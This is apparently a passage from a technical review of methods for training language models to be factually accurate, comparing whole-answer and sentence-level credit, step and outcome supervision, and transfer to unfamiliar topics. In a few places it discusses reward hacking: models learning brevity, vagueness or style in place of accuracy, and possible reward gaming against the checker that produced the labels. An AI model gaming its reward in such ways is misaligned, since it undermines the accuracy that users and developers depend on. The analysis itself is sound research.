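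Even whole-answer training moves most sentences in the right direction, raising eight of the thirteen true ones and lowering five of the seven false ones. If similar sentences recur in many pairs, the wrong updates partly cancel out, and the main drawback of whole-answer credit is that it needs more data. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) describes one way this happens in online training. Several answers in a group often begin with the same words, and those words in effect receive the average reward of all the answers that share them. A true opening sentence can therefore gain credit even if one of the biographies that begin with it contains serious errors later.

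### Learning style instead of accuracy

Averaging doesn't help if the wrong pushes follow a pattern. Suppose the more accurate answers in the training pairs also tend to be shorter. A model can then win most pairs by writing less, without learning anything about which claims are true. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats factuality as an attribute that determines an answer's quality, and length and formatting as attributes that may only correlate with quality in the training data.

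Length is a realistic example. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 words, the evidence supported 94.5 per cent of the claims, compared with 90.5 per cent at about 500 words. Ranking answers by factual precision will therefore tend to favour short ones, even if every label is correct. A model that has learned only to be brief loses that advantage when a user asks for 500 words.

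Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse how DPO picks up such features. In their simplified model, an answer's implicit reward is a weighted sum of its features, so the difference in reward between the winner and the loser of a pair is

$$\beta\big(\tilde\theta_c^{\top}\Delta\phi_c+\tilde\theta_s^{\top}\Delta\phi_s\big)$$

Here $\Delta\phi_c$ is the difference between the two answers in the features that make an answer better, $\Delta\phi_s$ is their difference in spurious features, and each $\tilde\theta$ is the weight that training has added. Training can reduce the loss by changing either set of weights. The spurious weights grow in two ways. One is through a difference in averages, as when winners are shorter overall. The other can happen even if winners and losers have the same average length. If winners tend to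 be shorter when they are much more accurate than losers, and longer when they are only slightly more accurate, training gives length some of the credit for accuracy.

The post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* describes a test of this. The researchers trained a small language model to choose between two hotels, using data in which relevant features such as ratings were correlated with irrelevant ones such as street numbers. After ordinary DPO, the model chose poorly on test sets where the correlation was absent or reversed. More training pairs of the same kind would not have helped, because both routes depend on the distribution of the pairs and not on their number (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Tie Learning*).

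Reward models trained on human preferences have a similar weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured the correlation between an answer's superficial features and whether it was preferred to another. The average was 0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people, so the models gave higher scores to answers with features that people slightly disliked.

Finer-grained credit solves only part of this problem. A cautious tone or heavy use of lists usually runs through a whole answer, so the true sentences in the preferred answer have the same style as the false ones. Training that masks the false sentences still makes that style more probable. It would be better to raise the probability of the true sentences and lower that of the false ones within the same answer, because the effects on their shared features would largely cancel out.

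Sentence-level labels can also have their own spurious features. A vague claim like "She worked in science" is harder to get wrong than a date of birth, so true sentences may be vaguer on average than false ones. A model trained on those labels could learn to be vague, which would raise its factual precision on any subject but make its answers less useful.

Developers can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious features without changing the unit of credit. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add ties to the training data. These are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features, with the winner picked at random. A model gains nothing by relying on style in these pairs, so its weights on spurious features shrink. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) applies this idea to training a model on new facts. It chooses the winner of each tie to counter the prevailing style, so that the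 average difference in style between winners and losers starts at zero, though style and accuracy remain correlated across pairs. If sentence-level credit beats ordinary preference pairs on unfamiliar subjects, one explanation may be that it gives the model weaker style cues, and better-balanced pairs could do the same.

### How much harder is whole-answer feedback to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that coarse feedback hinders learning less than it seems to. They consider a task with $H$ steps, where at each step the model is in some state, takes an action and earns a reward. Process supervision reveals the reward for every step, whereas outcome supervision reveals only the total. Their method uses least squares to fit a reward to each step, so that the fitted rewards sum as closely as possible to the observed totals. Any algorithm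 that needs step rewards can then use the fitted ones.

The fitted rewards could be right in total but wrong in detail, because an overestimate at one step cancels an underestimate at another. The proof addresses this by using the fact that many sequences pass through the same state. What happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the sequence reached it. Errors made before the state are therefore followed by many different continuations, and later errors can't cancel them in every case. Something similar could work for facts. If "born in Warsaw" appears in hundreds of biographies of Marie Curie, each time alongside different claims, we can tell from the total scores alone that including it tends to raise the score.

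The theorem bounds the error in estimating how well a new model $\pi$ will do, given $n$ training sequences from an older model $\pi_0$:

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad C=\sup_{h,\,s,\,a}\frac{p_h(s,a;\pi)}{p_h(s,a;\pi_0)}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the new model's true expected total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate based on the fitted rewards. $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. In the definition of $C$, $p_h(s,a;\pi)$ is the probability that the new model is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$, and the denominator is the same probability for the old model. If the new model does something ten times as often as the old one did, $C$ is at least 10.

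The coverage assumption requires the training data to contain, reasonably often, everything the new model might do. Then the data needed to reach a given error with outcome feedback grow with $C$ and with the cube of $H$. Standard methods that use step feedback also need data in proportion to $C$, so Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome feedback is no harder to learn from, apart from a polynomial factor in $H$. Many earlier analyses compared the probabilities of whole sequences, which can give a far larger ratio. If the new model is twice as likely to take each of 20 unrelated steps, the ratio is 2 for any one step but more than a million for the sequence.

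One problem with applying the theorem to language models is that when a model writes token by token, the state is all the text so far, so the final state contains the entire answer. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting their coefficient essentially becomes the ratio for whole sequences, which removes most of the advantage. The Warsaw example avoids this problem only if the fitted reward gives a claim the same value wherever it appears.

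The other problem, which matters more for distribution shift, is that $C$ can be infinite. This happens if the training data contain no questions about kidney disease, because the old model then has zero probability of reaching a state with such a question. The bound then guarantees nothing, and guarantees for step feedback that rely on the same coefficient fail too. The theorem is about how much data each kind of feedback needs where the data have coverage, so it gives no reason to expect either kind to transfer better.

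In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the near-equivalence to online training under a similar coverage condition, but they also construct a case where it fails. In a two-step problem whose reward depends on $d$ features, the number of trials a learner needs grows roughly with $d^2$ under step feedback, but exponentially with $d$ under outcome feedback alone.

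### Step and outcome supervision in mathematics

The best-known experiment supporting finer feedback comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained two reward models based on GPT-4 to pick out correct solutions to mathematics problems. The outcome model learned from whether each final answer was right. The step model learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps, with labellers stopping at the first mistake in each solution.

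The test under shift used recent exams, released after GPT-4's pre-training data had been compiled. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each question, and each reward model chose one. The baseline was a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer.

| Exam | Questions | Outcome model | Step model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
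| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

(The paper's text gives the total as 224, but the exam counts add up to 234.) The step model scored highest on every exam, while the outcome model did worse than the majority vote on three of the four. Lightman and colleagues attribute the step model's strength to easier credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so marking an attempt wrong gives little information compared with locating the mistake.

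The two reward models in the exam comparison had different training data, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The outcome model's training set was about ten times as large, and the step model's consisted mostly of persuasive wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, in which a large step model supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions. Step labels gave better results there too, but the test covered only problems like those in the training set. Both experiments used the reward models only to choose among existing solutions, whereas a factuality reward has to train the model that writes the responses.

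Later work found that step verifiers had less of an advantage outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared step and outcome verifiers on 14 subjects. In mathematics, where people had labelled the steps, a standard step verifier beat its outcome counterpart. Across the 14 subjects, where a language model had labelled the steps, the two did about equally well. The best verifier overall wrote out its reasoning and then gave a single verdict on the solution. When the researchers flipped some of the step labels in the mathematics data, the standard step verifier was highly sensitive to the errors.

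Long solutions were also difficult to verify. The standard step verifier scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so one misjudged step can give a correct solution a low score. If a verifier judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it judges every step correctly in 77 per cent of five-step solutions but only 36 per cent of twenty-step ones. An all-or-nothing factuality reward built from claim verdicts would have the same weakness, but averaging over claims would avoid it, since one wrong verdict in twenty changes the score by only 5 percentage points.

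There is also evidence that models can learn to check steps without step labels. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution. DeepSeek-R1, which had learned from rewards for final answers, scored 83.5, while the best model trained on step labels scored 78.3. The models also differed in many other ways, so this shows only that step labels are not essential. In some cases, when models judged their own solutions to difficult problems, fewer than 10 per cent of the solutions they accepted were correct.

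Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a verifier to write out its reasoning, label each step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. They rewarded only the final verdict, but GRPO applied the resulting advantage to everything the verifier had written. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model's score on the same mistake-finding test rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

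The method did not always work. When the verifier had to give its labels without writing out its reasoning, step-checking improved by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same model with reasoning. One weaker starting model kept getting better at judging whole solutions, while its step-checking peaked early and then declined. On tasks where a model uses tools over several turns, average gains were only 2.5 to 5.4 points. The subset closest to factual writing was HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several sources. There, two models gained 0.8 points and a third lost 3.2.

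Fan and colleagues offer an inequality that helps explain these differences:

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information that the written reasoning $Z$ contains about the step labels $Y$, beyond the model's initial representation $R$ of the problem and solution. On the right, $H(D\mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the correct verdict $D$ before any reasoning. The term $H_b(P_e)$ depends on the error rate of the model's verdict and is small when errors are rare. The last term is the uncertainty about the correct verdict that would remain even if one knew every step label. Outcome training is guaranteed to produce step-checking only when the correct verdict is hard to guess, the model learns to predict it accurately, and the step labels largely determine it.

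For factual answers, the last term is zero if the verdict means "contains no false claim", because the claim labels determine the verdict. It could be large if the verdict is a general preference, which also depends on tone and detail. Whole-answer rewards based on fact-checking are therefore better candidates than preference rewards for teaching a model to check claims. But a fact-checking verdict may be easy to guess. If each of 20 claims has a 90 per cent chance of being true, about 88 per cent of answers contain an error, so a verifier that rejects every answer is right about 88 per cent of the time.

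Learning to solve problems may also have a different effect from learning to judge solutions. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained models with verifiable rewards, then tested how well they judged their own work. The models got better at judging final answers but sometimes got worse at judging full reasoning.

### Where a biography differs from a proof

Later steps in a proof rely on earlier ones, which is why Lightman and colleagues could stop labelling at the first mistake, but many claims in a biography don't depend on the claims before them. Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones by altering the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and having the model continue from there. Precision in the first sentence fell from 97.1 to 83.0 per cent, but in the rest of the biography it was 91.2 per cent after an altered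 first sentence and 90.8 per cent after the original. In unaltered biographies, an error made the next claim slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after that. A wrong birth date is a mild test because few later facts depend on it. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of what follows will be wrong.

The case for finer labels is stronger for independent claims than for mathematics. Labels that stop at the first mistake in a ten-step proof distinguish 11 outcomes, because the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps or there can be none. Ten independent claims in a biography can be true or false in 1,024 combinations, but a score for the whole biography gives only the number of true claims, which has 11 possible values.

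*VeriGate* (2026) describes a usual trade-off in reasoning tasks, in which outcome rewards are sparse but reliable, while step rewards are more detailed but come from learned models that can be biased. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a key. A biography has no such key, and the same kind of fallible checker usually judges both the whole text and individual claims. Whole-answer feedback therefore loses much of the reliability that makes it attractive in mathematics.

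The independence of claims is a disadvantage for transfer, though. Credit for factoring a quadratic correctly can help with new problems because many of them require factoring, while credit for stating Curie's birthplace correctly helps only with questions about Curie. If training on biographies improves answers about kidney disease, it must teach something more general, such as a habit of stating what the model knows well and leaving out what it would have to guess.

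Sentence-level credit should teach that habit more clearly if a model's true sentences are usually the ones it is surer of. Zhao and colleagues have some indirect evidence that they are. GPT-4o was 2 to 3 points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on each. They infer that the model uses its more reliable facts first, then less certain ones.

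## Training on whole answers ranked by accuracy or preference

Methods that give credit to whole answers can label one answer as better based on its general quality or its accuracy. Comparing the two shows how much the choice of label matters when the unit of credit stays the same.

### General preferences on unfamiliar questions

In a January 2026 study, Karouzos and colleagues trained two pre-trained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, in one domain and tested them in another. For summarization, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For helpfulness, they trained on an engineering forum and tested on a cooking forum. For safety, they trained on requests about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence. A language model compared each summarization and helpfulness output with a human-written one, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model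 won. The safety score is the percentage of responses that an automatic filter did not flag as unsafe.

The study covered three offline methods and two online ones, all of which assign credit to the whole answer. The offline methods included DPO and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The online methods were GRPO and the older PPO. In the basic set-up, all the training data came from the first domain.

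The most striking result came from Llama's summaries, where DPO's win rate was 89.9 per cent on Reddit posts but 58.1 per cent on news. That gap was 31.8 points, compared with 3.8 points for GRPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods specialize too much in the training domain. They attribute this to offline training repeatedly reinforcing whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in a fixed set of pairs.

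But GRPO's win rate on news was 58.8 per cent, almost the same as DPO's. Its gap was small because it did much worse on Reddit. Retained gains, calculated from the study's scores with the pre-trained model as the starting point, give a different picture from the gaps:

| Task and model | Method | In-domain score | Out-of-domain score | Gap after training | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
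| Summarization, Llama | DPO | 45.0 → 89.9 | 16.0 → 58.1 | 31.8 | 0.94 |
| Summarization, Llama | GRPO | 45.0 → 62.6 | 16.0 → 58.8 | 3.8 | 2.43 |
| Helpfulness, Llama | DPO | 54.6 → 60.7 | 61.4 → 61.5 | −0.7 | 0.01 |
| Safety, OLMo | DPO | 35.9 → 55.2 | 48.2 → 58.1 | −2.9 | 0.51 |
| Safety, OLMo | KTO | 35.9 → 74.5 | 48.2 → 76.5 | −2.0 | 0.73 |

The first three rows include an earlier stage in which the model imitated good answers from the training domain. In summarization, that stage alone raised Llama to 59.6 per cent on Reddit and 36.1 per cent on news. DPO then added 30 points on Reddit and 22 on news, a retained gain of 0.73. GRPO added 3 points on Reddit and 23 on news, but its ratio of 7.6 is high mostly because it improved so little in-domain. The online advantage also did not appear on OLMo, where DPO's gap in the same set-up was within a point of zero and GRPO's was 8.3.

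The helpfulness result is misleading in the opposite direction, making transfer look better than it was. DPO training improved Llama's engineering answers by 6 points but its cooking answers by only 0.1, so almost none of the gain carried over. Karouzos and colleagues describe this task as largely invariant to domain shift because the gaps were close to zero.

The judge also missed a difference in style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the DPO model wrote about fat, smoke and oven fires, as an engineer might. A second judge, told to penalize answers whose style didn't suit a cooking forum, gave that model a win rate 3.8 points lower.

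Adding examples from the new domain helped more than changing the algorithm. The researchers had a larger model write news summaries and used them as the preferred summaries in new pairs. DPO on those pairs reached 78.5 per cent on news, compared with 62.9 per cent when the larger model summarised Reddit posts instead, so most of the benefit came from the subject matter rather than the larger model's better writing. A tenth of the news pairs worked nearly as well, at 77.1 per cent. However, the resulting summaries were less varied. About 10 per cent followed the larger model's template, with openings such as "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 per cent after training on Reddit alone.

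None of these scores measures factual accuracy, since a summary can win a comparison and still contain errors. Each task tests transfer in only one direction. The study still shows that rewarding whole answers can produce gains that carry over, and that how much carries over varies greatly with the task, the model and the training questions.

### When preferred answers are less accurate

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that a higher win rate can come with more false claims. The researchers trained Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, to imitate 3,200 human-written answers. The model then wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further instructions and rated them for helpfulness. Finally, the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-rated answer in each set of four over the lowest-rated one.

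Judges preferred the answers after DPO to those before it 73 per cent of the time. But factual precision on biographies fell from 53.1 per cent for the pre-trained model given five examples to 44.7 per cent after imitation and 42.3 per cent after DPO. Biographies grew 22 per cent longer during the DPO stage, gaining an average of 3.5 true claims and 8.2 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of the net addition was true. This fits Zhao and colleagues' inference that a model uses its more reliable facts first.

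The effect depended on the questions. On a set of general requests for information, training with DPO for helpfulness raised precision from 38.6 to 41.6 per cent.

Lin and colleagues traced part of the drop in accuracy during the imitation stage to training on unfamiliar content. In a pilot study, they had the smaller Llama-2 7B write biographies with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The passages raised its precision from 39.1 to 55.4 per cent. The researchers then trained the model to imitate one set of biographies or the other and tested it without passages. Its precision was 35.7 per cent after imitating the more accurate biographies and 37.9 per cent after imitating its own unaided ones.

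The choice of pairs mattered even more in DPO. Precision fell to 23.5 per cent when the preferred biographies were based on retrieved passages and the rejected ones were written unaided. It rose to 41.6 per cent when the model wrote both biographies unaided and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. Lin and colleagues think this is because training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to make up similar ones.

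Another possible cause is a spurious feature, since the model wrote every winner in the harmful pairs with retrieved passages and every loser without them. Training made the model less accurate even though the winners were more accurate on average. Using the model's own answers as both winners and losers avoids both problems.

### Ranking answers by the share of true claims

In 2023, Tian and colleagues used a fact-checker to rank a model's own answers. In their method, FactTune, the model first writes ten biographies of each of 296 people for one task and six answers to each of 900 medical questions for the other. FActScore rates each answer, and any two answers to the same question with different scores become a preference pair. This produces up to about 13,000 pairs per task for DPO training.

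The tests used 59 other people and 50 other medical conditions. With Llama-2 7B, precision was 89.5 per cent on biographies and 78.3 per cent on medical questions, compared with 70.1 and 63.5 per cent for a model trained only to imitate sample answers. The average number of true claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 while false claims fell from 5.2 to 2.0, so the improvement did not come from saying less.

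These results allow a fair comparison with the same model before accuracy training, but a weaker one with training on general preferences. Llama-2-Chat, the developer's own version trained on human preferences, scored 74.8 per cent on biographies and 63.6 per cent on medical questions. However, it was trained to handle all kinds of requests, while FactTune was trained on the same two kinds of question used in the test. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-Chat itself, precision rose to 83.1 and 68.2 per cent, which shows that accuracy training can improve a model already trained on preferences. The tests changed the person or condition but not the task, so they provide little evidence about broader shifts. Gu and colleagues later used FactTune as a baseline for sentence-level credit.

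Tian and colleagues also had people check the answers of an older model, Llama-1 7B, before and after training. The gain on biographies was 26 points by human check and 25 by FActScore, but on medical questions it was 18 points by human check and 27 by FActScore. An error that differs this much between biographies and medical questions would distort an estimate of the retained gain.

A second version of FactTune needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, samples 20 answers from the model and records the share that give the most common answer. This share measures the model's confidence about the topic, but not whether the claim matches the most common answer. A claim that Ma plays the flute would therefore receive the same score as a claim that he plays the cello. The method still raised Llama-2's precision to 84.6 per cent on biographies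 and 70.4 per cent on medical questions.

Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to a general assistant. Their method, FLAME, first has the model classify whether an instruction calls for facts. If it does, the model is trained to imitate its own answers instead of human ones. The DPO stage adds accuracy pairs to the usual helpfulness pairs. Each accuracy pair contrasts the answer with the highest share of true claims with the one with the lowest. The researchers discard an accuracy pair if its two answers differ by more than half a point on a five-point helpfulness scale, to reduce the risk of confusing accuracy with general quality.

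They also tested parts of the method separately. The table shows the percentage factual precision on biographies, the general requests for information (Alpaca Fact) and a mixed set of factual instructions (FAVA). Win rates are against the model trained on helpfulness pairs.

| Pairs used in DPO | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | True / false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
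| None (imitation only) | 27.1 | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Helpfulness | 50.0 | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Accuracy | 40.8 | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Both | 51.7 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| Both, after FLAME's imitation stage | 51.2 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |

The second and third rows come close to a direct test of accuracy labels against general preferences. Both models started from the same point and were trained on ranked pairs of whole answers. Training on 3,315 accuracy pairs led to precision 5 to 7 points higher on all three sets than training on 18,454 helpfulness pairs. The accuracy pairs covered only factual instructions, however, so the two models did not train on the same questions. On biographies, part of the difference came from leaving things out, since the accuracy-trained model stated fewer true claims as well as fewer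 false ones. On Alpaca Fact, it stated slightly more true claims than before DPO and a third fewer false ones.

The full method improved accuracy over ordinary preference training without any apparent loss of helpfulness. When Amatya and colleagues retrained it, they reproduced the accuracy result but not the one for helpfulness. The original study doesn't show that the gain holds under distribution shift, because the training instructions were varied and none of the three test sets is clearly in-domain. The study also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, and compared the models' answers with truthful reference answers. Adding accuracy pairs brought the DPO models' wording closer to the references on two measures of similarity. But the two measures ranked the imitation-only model and the DPO models in opposite orders, probably because the answers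 differed in length, so they are weak evidence about truthfulness.

Lin and colleagues tested judging answers sentence by sentence, but not assigning credit that way. They ranked answers by the number of errors a checker found and compared the ranking with one based on human annotations. The correlation was 0.34 when the checker judged claims and 0.25 when it judged sentences. Judging smaller units can therefore improve the ranking even if credit is assigned to the whole answer.

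Another refinement, having the model skip sentences that needed no checking, such as "Of course", lowered biography precision after training from 45.0 to 42.9 per cent. The researchers suspect that the model was poor at deciding which sentences to skip.

### Agreement among the model's own answers

In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) rank answers without a fact-checker. They assume that a model tends to repeat accurate claims across its answers and vary made-up ones. Their method, ACPO, samples 30 answers to each question, splits them into sentences and uses a small language model to group sentences with similar meanings. A sentence adds 1 to its answer's score if its group contains at least two sentences, and subtracts 1 if it stands alone. DPO then trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer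 to the lowest-scoring one.

An answer with seven sentences that have a match elsewhere and three that don't scores 7 − 3 = 4. An answer with five of each scores 0, so the first would be preferred if these were the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The score also rewards length when most sentences have a match, since fourteen matched and six unmatched sentences would score 8. A false statement raises the score if the model repeats it in many samples.

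The researchers trained on 2,097 questions from LongFact, which asks for long answers on 38 topics, and tested on other LongFact questions and on biographies. For comparison, they trained the same models with *FactAlign*, the Wikipedia-based method that adds credit for single sentences. The scores are factual precision in per cent, with retained gains calculated from them:

| Model | Training | LongFact | Biographies | Retained gain | Claims per biography |
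|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 79.8 | 55.9 | – | 61.0 |
| | *FactAlign* | 83.3 | 57.1 | 0.34 | 56.7 |
| | ACPO | 82.1 | 58.0 | 0.91 | 68.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 78.0 | 41.7 | – | 88.4 |
| | *FactAlign* | 81.2 | 47.1 | 1.69 | 100.9 |
| | ACPO | 84.6 | 51.8 | 1.53 | 67.1 |

ACPO had the higher biography score with both models, but *FactAlign* had the higher retained gain with Phi-3. Some of these differences are small enough to be affected by minor choices, such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The untrained Phi-3's biography score of 41.7 matches its result at temperature 0.6, but it scored 42.9 at temperature 0, the setting used for ACPO. That 1.2-point difference is as large as *FactAlign*'s entire gain on Llama's biographies.

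The study lets us compare whole-answer credit with the untrained model, and it is one of the few that also compare it with a method that uses finer credit. Whole-answer credit did better in three of the four tests. But the methods also differ in where their labels come from, in their training algorithm (DPO or KTO) and in how they reward length. *FactAlign* aims to balance precision and recall, and on Phi-3's biographies it produced about 48 supported claims per answer, compared with 35 for ACPO and 37 for the untrained model. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the results whether sentence-level credit helped or hurt.

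Chen and colleagues also tested whether brevity could explain ACPO's gain on Phi-3. When they trained the model to prefer the shortest of its sampled answers, its biographies averaged only 10.6 claims. Precision was 42.8 per cent, about the same as without training, so learning to write less was not enough by itself. A version trained to prefer the longest answers scored 41.3 per cent. Removing the penalty for unmatched sentences reduced ACPO's biography score from 51.8 to 46.9 per cent and raised the number of claims to about 100.

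After a second round of training, the average consistency score of Phi-3's biographies, the measure used as the reward, rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but their precision fell from 51.8 to 48.2 per cent. Biographies were outside the training domain, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on LongFact. Precision was still higher than the untrained model's.

### One accuracy label per answer

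F-DPO, the method in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, corrects ordinary preference pairs for accuracy. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as accurate or inaccurate. If only the rejected answer is accurate, the method swaps the two. If both have the same label, the original preference stands. In the earlier example, "Canberra" would replace the answer about Sydney as the preferred answer.

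F-DPO also trains harder on pairs in which only the winner is accurate. In the notation used for DPO above, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\lambda d]\big)$$

Here $d$ is 1 for a pair with one accurate and one inaccurate answer and 0 for any other pair, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the extra demand. In the earlier DPO example, training had reduced the loss to 0.31. With $\lambda$ at 100, as in the main experiments, the bracket would be −90 and the loss about 9. This pair would already have less influence on training under ordinary DPO, but under F-DPO its influence stays close to the maximum.

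The researchers trained seven models on 45,000 pairs, some of them made by inserting errors into correct answers. They measured the hallucination rate, the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for accuracy. Ordinary DPO raised this rate in five of the seven models, in line with Lin and colleagues' findings on biographies. F-DPO lowered it below the untrained model's rate in six. The rate fell most in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4 to 8.4 per cent, and rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B, from 9.8 to 11.6 per cent.

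In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of the label, the researchers swapped the mislabelled pairs but otherwise used ordinary DPO. The hallucination rate fell in all five models tested, for example from 8.0 to 3.6 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B and from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent in Qwen3-8B. Credit still went to whole answers and only the choice of winner changed, so this is good evidence that accuracy labels can improve on general preferences, at least in-domain.

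The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results. Its scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but they reflected more than factual accuracy. In one example, a user asked for help breaking an agency's encryption. GPT-4o-mini gave a compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality, partly because the answer was unethical, and gave a refusal 9. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

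Outside the training domain, the results depended on the test. The researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. It chose the correct answer 50.0 per cent of the time before training, 47.2 per cent after ordinary DPO and 58.5 per cent after F-DPO. The questions and format were both new, so this does test transfer, but the model only had to prefer one of several ready-made answers. When it wrote its own answers, they became slightly less similar to the truthful reference answers, which the researchers attributed to more cautious and concise writing.

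On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions that required full answers, the accuracy scores of all seven models hardly changed. Qwen2.5-14B went from 8.88 to 8.83 out of 10. Qwen3-8B, which had gained 2.64 points in-domain, lost 0.15. Among the six models that improved in-domain, the retained gain ranged from −0.06 to 0.23. Most of the untrained models already scored above 8.4, which left little room for improvement. A harder set of open-ended questions might have shown more transfer. The study compares F-DPO with untrained models and with training on general preferences, but not with any method that assigns credit to individual sentences.

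## Training with credit for each sentence

Two methods assign credit to each sentence, and both were tested on unfamiliar topics. Mask-DPO, by Gu and colleagues, leaves the misleading sentences out of ordinary preference pairs. *FactAlign*, from the year before, labels each sentence as good or bad and doesn't use preference pairs.

### From sampled answers to a masked loss

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. A topic is usually the thing a question asks about, such as the hei-tiki, a Māori neck pendant.

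The model writes 32 answers to each question. A checker called ANAH-v2 then sorts each sentence into one of four classes: no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. The first two classes count as correct, so a sentence with no facts, such as "I hope this helps", earns as much credit as a true statement. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences is the winner, and the one with the smallest share is the loser. The researchers discard a pair if the winner has no correct sentences or the loser has no incorrect ones, because one side of the comparison would be empty.

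The loss is the DPO loss with some of its terms left out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct in }y_w}h(s_i)\;-\;\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect in }y_l}h(s_j)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $h(s_i)$ is the log-ratio for one sentence, given the question and the text before it. For the two Curie biographies, the first sum covers A's three true sentences and the second covers B's three false ones. Neither sum includes the wrong date of death in A or the true sentence about radium in B. Training no longer makes the wrong date more likely, but it doesn't make it less likely either.

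A masked sentence stays in the context for later sentences, so when a true sentence follows a false one, the model learns to write the true sentence after the false one. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which studies models that mention objects missing from an image, criticizes Mask-DPO for not adequately considering the effect of masked text. In the 2025 paper's experiments, the choice of masked context greatly affected the results.

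### The same labels with and without the mask

The mask's effect is easiest to see in an experiment in which Gu and colleagues trained one model with Mask-DPO and another with plain DPO, using ANAH-v2's labels for both. This is close to the fair test of finer credit described earlier, in which only the words that receive credit change. They tested both models on 177 questions about topics absent from training. Because ANAH-v2 had made the training labels, they scored the answers with FActScore as well as ANAH-v2.

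| Training | Correct / incorrect sentences (ANAH-v2) | ANAH-v2 score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 461 / 476 | 49.19 | 19.43 |
| FactTune | 657 / 499 | 56.83 | 22.67 |
| Plain DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 447 / 206 | 68.44 | 23.43 |
| Mask-DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 548 / 161 | 77.53 | 25.56 |

Masking added 9.1 points to plain DPO's gain of 19.3 under the checker that made the labels, and 2.1 points to its gain of 4.0 under FActScore. It therefore increased the gain by about half under both checkers. FActScore rejected most claims from every model on these questions and may have understated every gain, so masking's smaller benefit under FActScore could be a sign of reward gaming but doesn't prove it.

 

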